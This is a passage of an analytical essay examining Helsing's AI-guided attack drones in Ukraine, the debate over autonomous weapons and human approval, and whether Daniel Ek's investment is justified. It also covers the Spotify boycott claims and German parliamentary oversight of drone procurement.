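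If all three functions were missing, the HX-2s in these trials were little more than remotely flown drones, less autonomous than Deerhoof feared and much less so than Helsing had advertised. The trouble with jamming is consistent with the functions being missing but doesn't prove it, since even a fully equipped HX-2 has to turn back if it loses contact before the operator approves a target.

The ministry said its management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Helsing said it did not know of the document and denied that many drones had failed to take off. In a statement the same day, Helsing (2026) cited hit rates at or very near 100 per cent in military tests in Germany, the United Kingdom and Kenya. It added that the HX-2 had been approved for frontline use and that the Ukrainian unit that tested it had requested over 1,000 additional drones.

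The hit rates do not measure how often the drones fail to launch, which was the complaint. If only a quarter take off, a hundred drones produce at most 25 hits. The crews in those three countries also did not face Russian jamming. The unit's request for another 1,000 drones is better evidence for Helsing, because soldiers would be unlikely to want that many if most failed to launch, but only Helsing has reported the request.

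The best independent account is DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (July 2026). A reporter from the German broadcaster joined an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine. The crew's commander, who uses the call sign Black, said the AI could identify targets independently. A pilot then confirms the target, and the drone flies the rest of the way on its own. At least some HX-2s therefore had working target recognition and terminal guidance by then, and they needed the pilot's approval, as Helsing says.

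On the flight that the reporter watched, the motor failed to start at first because of a problem connecting with the ground station. The drone took off on the second attempt, but the sky clouded over, the pilot struggled to navigate and the crew aborted the mission. On a later flight, after the reporter had left, the crew hit a truck and recorded it on video. Black said that the HX-2, like most drones, was vulnerable to electronic warfare, which contradicts the 2024 advertising. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment of their performance. It did not reply when DW asked for the hit rate at the end of April.

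The HF-1 had more of a track record. About 40 per cent of the HF-1s delivered were still in Ukraine's stores in November 2025, according to the German presentation. But Oleksandr Karpyuk, the senior sergeant in Black's unit, said Helsing had improved the drone after a poor start, and that it had hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk.

### The case against autonomous weapons

Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons concerns whether they can tell civilians from fighters. The ICRC argues that a soldier raising both hands to surrender and one lifting a rifle to fire may look much alike to a sensor. A truck carrying troops may look just like one carrying refugees. Even when the software classifies a target correctly, the target's legal status can change within seconds, for example when a soldier is wounded. Black said that the HX-2 cannot tell whether a target has already been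 destroyed, so it is unlikely to notice that the crew of a damaged vehicle has surrendered.

Defenders of autonomy reply that people make these mistakes too, and that a machine does not get tired or frightened. They add that the machine can be restricted to targets that are always military, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC largely accepts this last point. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others strictly. But the defenders' argument is stronger for a tank in an empty field than for the HX-2's work near Pokrovsk, where Black's crew was attacking supply routes. The ICRC gives trucks as an example of a target that software could easily confuse with civilian traffic.

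Critics also ask who would answer for a wrongful strike, since no court can punish a machine. The ICRC holds that people decide to launch the weapon and remain accountable for it. That is clear enough as law, but hard to apply to an operator who could not have known what the weapon would hit. Clarity is supposed to record every decision and who made it. Linnemann (2026), in *Clarity*, points out that this leaves open how much of the responsibility will fall on the operator. The record would make it easy to identify someone who had six seconds to check a proposal, but the commander who set that pace, or the company whose software made the mistake, might deserve more of the blame.

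The ICRC also warns that if both sides' weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene, a false alarm could escalate into an exchange of fire before anyone has checked it. The usual reply is that a side that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that armies may instead need to design these systems to operate at human speed, and use them that way, because decisions made before a system is used cannot replace control during its use.

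Speed matters more for some weapons than for others. A ship may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, and armed forces already use automatic defences for this, with a person supervising. An HX-2 can take half an hour to reach its target, so spending another ten seconds to look carefully would make little difference. The argument for speed is stronger for Centaur, because a pilot in air combat may have to react to a missile almost at once.

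### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the ordinary laws of war apply to them. Governments have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 member states. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026. Before a conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations.

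Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single country can block them. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

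Helsing says that a person approves each target the HX-2 attacks in Ukraine. If so, even the rules that the ICRC wants would not cover this use. They would cover the HX-2 if Helsing let it search for and attack targets on its own, which Brünjes called technically possible. Calibre Defence reports that Western armed forces also insist on human approval, so Helsing has a commercial reason to keep that function off. But no treaty on autonomous weapons would stop Helsing and a willing customer from dropping human approval.

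## Whether Europe's defence justifies the investment

Even if musicians on Spotify did help to make Ek rich, they have little to regret unless backing Helsing was wrong. Its supporters think it was right, and the most prominent of them have an interest in saying so. Ek chairs the company and profits if it grows. Gundbert Scherf is its co-chief executive and owns part of it. Kabachynskyi writes for United24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian state, whose army receives Helsing's drones. None of them sets out the whole argument, but together they argue roughly this:

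1. Russia is attacking Ukraine and threatens other European countries.
2. Armed defence against Russia is legitimate.
3. That defence needs cheap, AI-guided weapons in large numbers.
4. Private money is needed to build them in time.
5. Helsing's weapons go only to that defence.

If all five claims are true, the investment was justified and perhaps admirable. The speakers may be right, but their interests are a reason to check their figures.

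### The threat from Russia and the pacifist objection

Russia has attacked Ukraine, but its threat to other countries is partly a forecast. Kabachynskyi points out that more than 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, where defenders shot down at most four, and that Russian fighter jets spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace days later. Torsten Reil, Helsing's other co-chief executive, told journalists that Russia builds or refurbishes about 1,500 tanks a year and stores most of them. He thinks Europe must assume Russia will use them, "probably not in Ukraine", Ukrinform reported.

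The tanks do not show what Russia intends, since a country that has lost many tanks would want a reserve anyway. Reil also has a commercial interest, because he sells drones that destroy tanks. But an invasion of Poland or Estonia would be so destructive that even a small chance of one is a good reason to prepare to deter it.

Pacifists reject the second premise. They refuse all weapons work, even for a country under attack, because the people those weapons kill are still people. The usual reply is that leaving Ukraine unarmed would not stop the killing and would let Russia dictate how the war ends. I find nothing in the musicians' statements that answers this reply as an argument about what governments should do.

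The reply is weaker against an individual who refuses to take part. Countries at war have exempted conscientious objectors without conceding that the war was wrong, and a musician can likewise refuse to contribute while accepting that Ukraine will fight. The objector still depends on other people to fight.

People who refuse to pay for drones can still help Ukraine. In March 2023 Massive Attack's Robert Del Naja and the Ukrainian singer Sviatoslav Vakarchuk released a remix whose vinyl sales raised money to rebuild homes near Kyiv, according to UNITED24 Media's *Massive Attack Removes Music From Spotify in Protest* (2025). Most of the musicians who left Spotify objected to AI weapons or to how Ek used his wealth, and did not say they opposed all arms.

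### Whether Ukraine needs these drones

Scherf's first argument for AI is about production. European arms makers have struggled to increase production of conventional weapons, even with two or three shifts a day, because the hardware is complicated. Simpler hardware with better software, an approach Scherf calls "autonomous mass", would be quicker to make in large numbers. In July 2025 Helsing's factory in southern Germany was making over 450 HX-2s a month and had the capacity to make 1,000.

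Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, doubted that swarms of such drones were what Ukraine most needed. Gady said in BNN Bloomberg's *AI startup Helsing is now making attack drones for Europe* (2024) that swarms still take many soldiers to operate, are hard to coordinate and would be an "auxiliary tool". However, Janes reported that resistance to jamming was one of the Ukrainian government's main requirements when it began working with Helsing in 2024. Helsing also told Ukrinform that it had been considering software for artillery until its Ukrainian partners asked for strike drones with a range of 40 to 100 kilometres. Gady may be right about swarms, but Ukraine had good reason to want individual drones that could withstand jamming.

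It is harder to show that Helsing's drones were worth the price. Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones* sets out complaints from Ukrainian soldiers and others that Bloomberg published in April 2025. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a Ukrainian soldier, said an HF-1 cost €16,700 and a similar drone no more than €2,200. Helsing's partner Terminal Autonomy had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800. Simon Brünjes of Helsing denied that the price was so high but would not give the real one.

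At Karpiuk's prices, one HF-1 costs as much as 7.6 of the cheaper drones. If both attack the same kinds of target, the HF-1 is the better buy only if it hits 7.6 times as often. An HF-1 that never missed would be worth the extra money only if the cheaper drone hit less than about 13 per cent of the time, and if the HF-1 hit half its targets, that threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. Heavy jamming might reduce the cheaper drone's hit rate that far. A full comparison would also count range and the danger to crews. Brünjes said that drones with Helsing's software had destroyed equipment worth "up to 20 times" their cost, but that figure describes the best results rather than the average.

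Soldiers also told Bloomberg that the software worked less well than software on much cheaper drones. Maksym Sheremet, who founded a drone laboratory in Kyiv, disagreed, saying that Altra had problems but was now working really well, with weekly updates. Karpiuk also seems to have changed his mind, since he is apparently the sergeant who later spoke more favourably of the HF-1 to DW.

Bloomberg also criticised Helsing for announcing contracts too early. The German defence ministry had not yet agreed to pay for the 6,000 HX-2s promised to Ukraine and was waiting for Helsing to meet its conditions. By January 2026 the company said it was delivering several hundred a month, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*. That same month, Kyiv Post reported that Ukraine might not order any more. The evidence that Ukraine needs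 jamming-resistant drones is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it should buy Helsing's.

### Whether private money is needed

Ek's case for private investment is mostly about Europe's economy. In *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek* (MD MEETS, 2025), an interview with the publisher Mathias Döpfner, he said that Europe spends too little on research, partly because banks no longer finance risky inventions as they once did. He estimated that moving 1 per cent of Europeans' savings into venture capital would more than double the amount available. This argument supports investing in new companies generally, and would apply equally to medical ones.

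Scherf applies the argument to weapons by comparing them with COVID-19 vaccines. If every drug company had waited for a government contract before starting research, he said, "we'd still be wearing masks." Helsing likewise develops weapons before governments order them, as INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie* describes. This can save years, and the investors bear the loss if nobody buys the result. But governments also paid for much vaccine development and ordered doses in advance, so the pandemic equally shows what public money can do.

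Private money was also much easier to find by 2025. That October, Reil said the defence industry was in a bubble and that 80 per cent of Europe's defence start-ups "probably won't make it", according to Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025). The claim that Helsing needed Ek is therefore strongest for Prima Materia's first investment, in 2021.

Private investors also gain influence over what armies can buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, argues that technology companies are changing how far states control their own military power. Someone who pays for a prototype helps decide which weapons are available when an army needs one. Scherf would presumably reply that Helsing builds what soldiers ask for, as it did with the strike drones. That is fair in Ukraine's case, but Helsing's investors still decided whether to pay for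 what the soldiers wanted.

### Who may buy the weapons

Helsing promises to work only with democracies. Its *Dedication To Mission* says the company uses "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" to assess possible customers and that some cases need more thought, but it does not list the countries that qualify. Contrary Research, a site run by an investment firm, reports that the founders make the final decision and that the Economist's Democracy Index did not settle every case for them.

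Elections are also an imperfect guide to how a country will use weapons. Voters can elect a government that starts a war or abuses civilians, and that government would inherit any drones already in the country's stores. The Dutch peace organisation PAX (2026) proposes a test based on conduct, which a democracy could fail. It wants financial institutions to avoid the arms companies on its list unless the institutions persuade those companies to stop selling to countries where there is a credible risk of serious human rights violations.

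Helsing's supporters can answer that the company does not decide alone who buys its weapons, because arms exports from Germany also need a government licence. That is a real safeguard, but it depends on who is in government, and other governments would license exports from factories outside Germany. The fifth premise may well be true of Helsing's sales so far, but whether it will be true of future sales depends on decisions that the founders and several governments have not yet made.

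### The mistaken link to Gaza

Many people who joined the boycott believed that Israel was using Helsing's products in Gaza. The European Broadcasting Union's fact-checking service, EBU Spotlight, found no evidence directly linking Helsing to operations in Israel.

It traced the belief largely to statements that addressed two campaigns at once. No Music for Genocide asks musicians to make their recordings unavailable in Israel, and more than 1,000 musicians and labels had joined by November 2025. Massive Attack announced its support for that campaign, then immediately discussed Helsing. The band wrote "in the separate case of Spotify", but the distinction was easy to miss when people shared only fragments of posts. Xiu Xiu suggested a connection with Israel without giving evidence. In Spain, activists threw red paint at an FC Barcelona shop because Spotify sponsored the club, and said that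 Israel used weapons from the company Ek financed.

Others pointed to Saab, which has invested in Helsing and has suppliers in Israel. But buying parts from Israeli companies is different from selling them weapons, and the buyer is Saab, not Helsing.

In September 2025, Helsing called the Gaza claims misinformation and said its technology was in use "for defence against the Russian aggression in Ukraine only", apart from deterrence in European countries. Arms deals can be secret, so a company's denial would not be enough on its own, but nobody has produced evidence against this one. People can object to Ek's investment without relying on the Gaza claim, but anyone who left Spotify only because of it acted on a mistaken belief.

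Helsing's pledge to sell only to democracies does not clearly rule out a future sale to Israel, which holds competitive elections. The company's denial concerned where its products were in 2025, not future customers.

### The charge about Yandex

Kabachynskyi accused Massive Attack of hypocrisy because its music was still on Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service. Yandex pays taxes in Russia, so by his reasoning the band was helping to pay for the missiles that hit Ukrainian cities. Yandex Music also operates in Israel, where the band was trying to withhold its music.

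If Massive Attack knew about this and could have stopped it, leaving Spotify first was inconsistent. But UNITED24 Media's own news report said it was unclear whether the band's label had put the music there, a doubt that Kabachynskyi's article leaves out.

If the charge were entirely true, it would be a reason for the band to leave Yandex as well, but it would not answer the objection to Helsing. It also relies on the same assumption as the boycott, that musicians support whatever a streaming service's revenue eventually pays for.

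### What Germany's parliament controls

Germany's first order of attack drones for its own army is a good test of whether elected politicians can control companies like Helsing. The Bundestag's budget committee must approve every defence purchase above €25 million, as Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* explains. On 25 February 2026, the committee approved contracts worth about €269 million each for Helsing's HX-2 and the Virtus, a drone made by Stark Defence in Berlin.

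The defence ministry had wanted options that, according to DroneXL, could have raised Helsing's contract to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion. The committee capped each at €1 billion because its members feared "billions in de facto budget commitments" without parliamentary control.

Any order above the cap needs a new vote, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). C4ISRNet's *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which lawmakers must also approve the optional purchases and the drones must prove technically mature. If that is right, parliament can stop the programme well before either company reaches €1 billion.

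According to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, the order covers 4,300 HX-2 drones, which works out to about €62,500 each. The drone itself may cost less, since such contracts often include training and ground equipment.

Parliament seems to have more control over spending than over quality. Helsing and Stark received equal sums, although DroneXL reports that all 17 flights of Helsing's HX-2 in German trials in October 2025 succeeded, while Stark's Virtus missed its target in all four attempts that month. Höller (2026) reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that both drones passed live-fire tests in November 2026, but that the procurement office did not publish the number of shots or the hit rates. Deliveries were due to start by the end of the year, and the German brigade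 in Lithuania is to receive the drones in 2027.

Lawmakers looked into one private investor, Peter Thiel, but not Ek. Thiel, an American billionaire and supporter of Donald Trump, owns part of Stark. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, asked the company about Thiel's influence and accepted its written assurance that he held less than 10 per cent and had no say in operations, according to AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026). Connor and Shelton (2026) reported in *Germany news* that the Greens and the Left still criticised the deal. Ek has closer ties to Helsing than Stark said Thiel had to it, so it would have been reasonable to ask the same questions about Ek.

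A planned €580 million contract would give Helsing a more central role. After a joint fighter project with France collapsed in June 2026, Germany chose Helsing to develop two experimental uncrewed aircraft and software that connects aircraft, drones, satellites and sensors. *Germany wants Helsing to build the brain of its next air war* (The Next Web, 2026), drawing on documents seen by Politico, reports that the ministry planned to avoid an open tender on national security grounds. A second stage in 2027 might go ahead without a new parliamentary vote. In July, the leaders of the far-right AfD were still formally asking the government what the project included (Weidel and Chrupalla, 2026).

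The ministry did protect itself in one way, by insisting that the state own the basic design. On 4 November Helsing gave the procurement office the source code of the project's central operating system, according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026). Germany could therefore ask another company to continue the work, although Helsing's engineers would know the code best and switching would take time.

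Ek cannot decide what the German army buys, because parliament's budget committee can refuse a purchase. In February the committee showed it was willing to give the ministry much less than the ministry wanted. But it votes on weapons that companies have already developed, often with investors' money, so investors can influence which weapons it has to choose from. Germany could reduce that influence by paying for more early development itself and giving the work to several competing companies. It plans to pay for the development under the €580 million contract, but Helsing would be the only main contractor.
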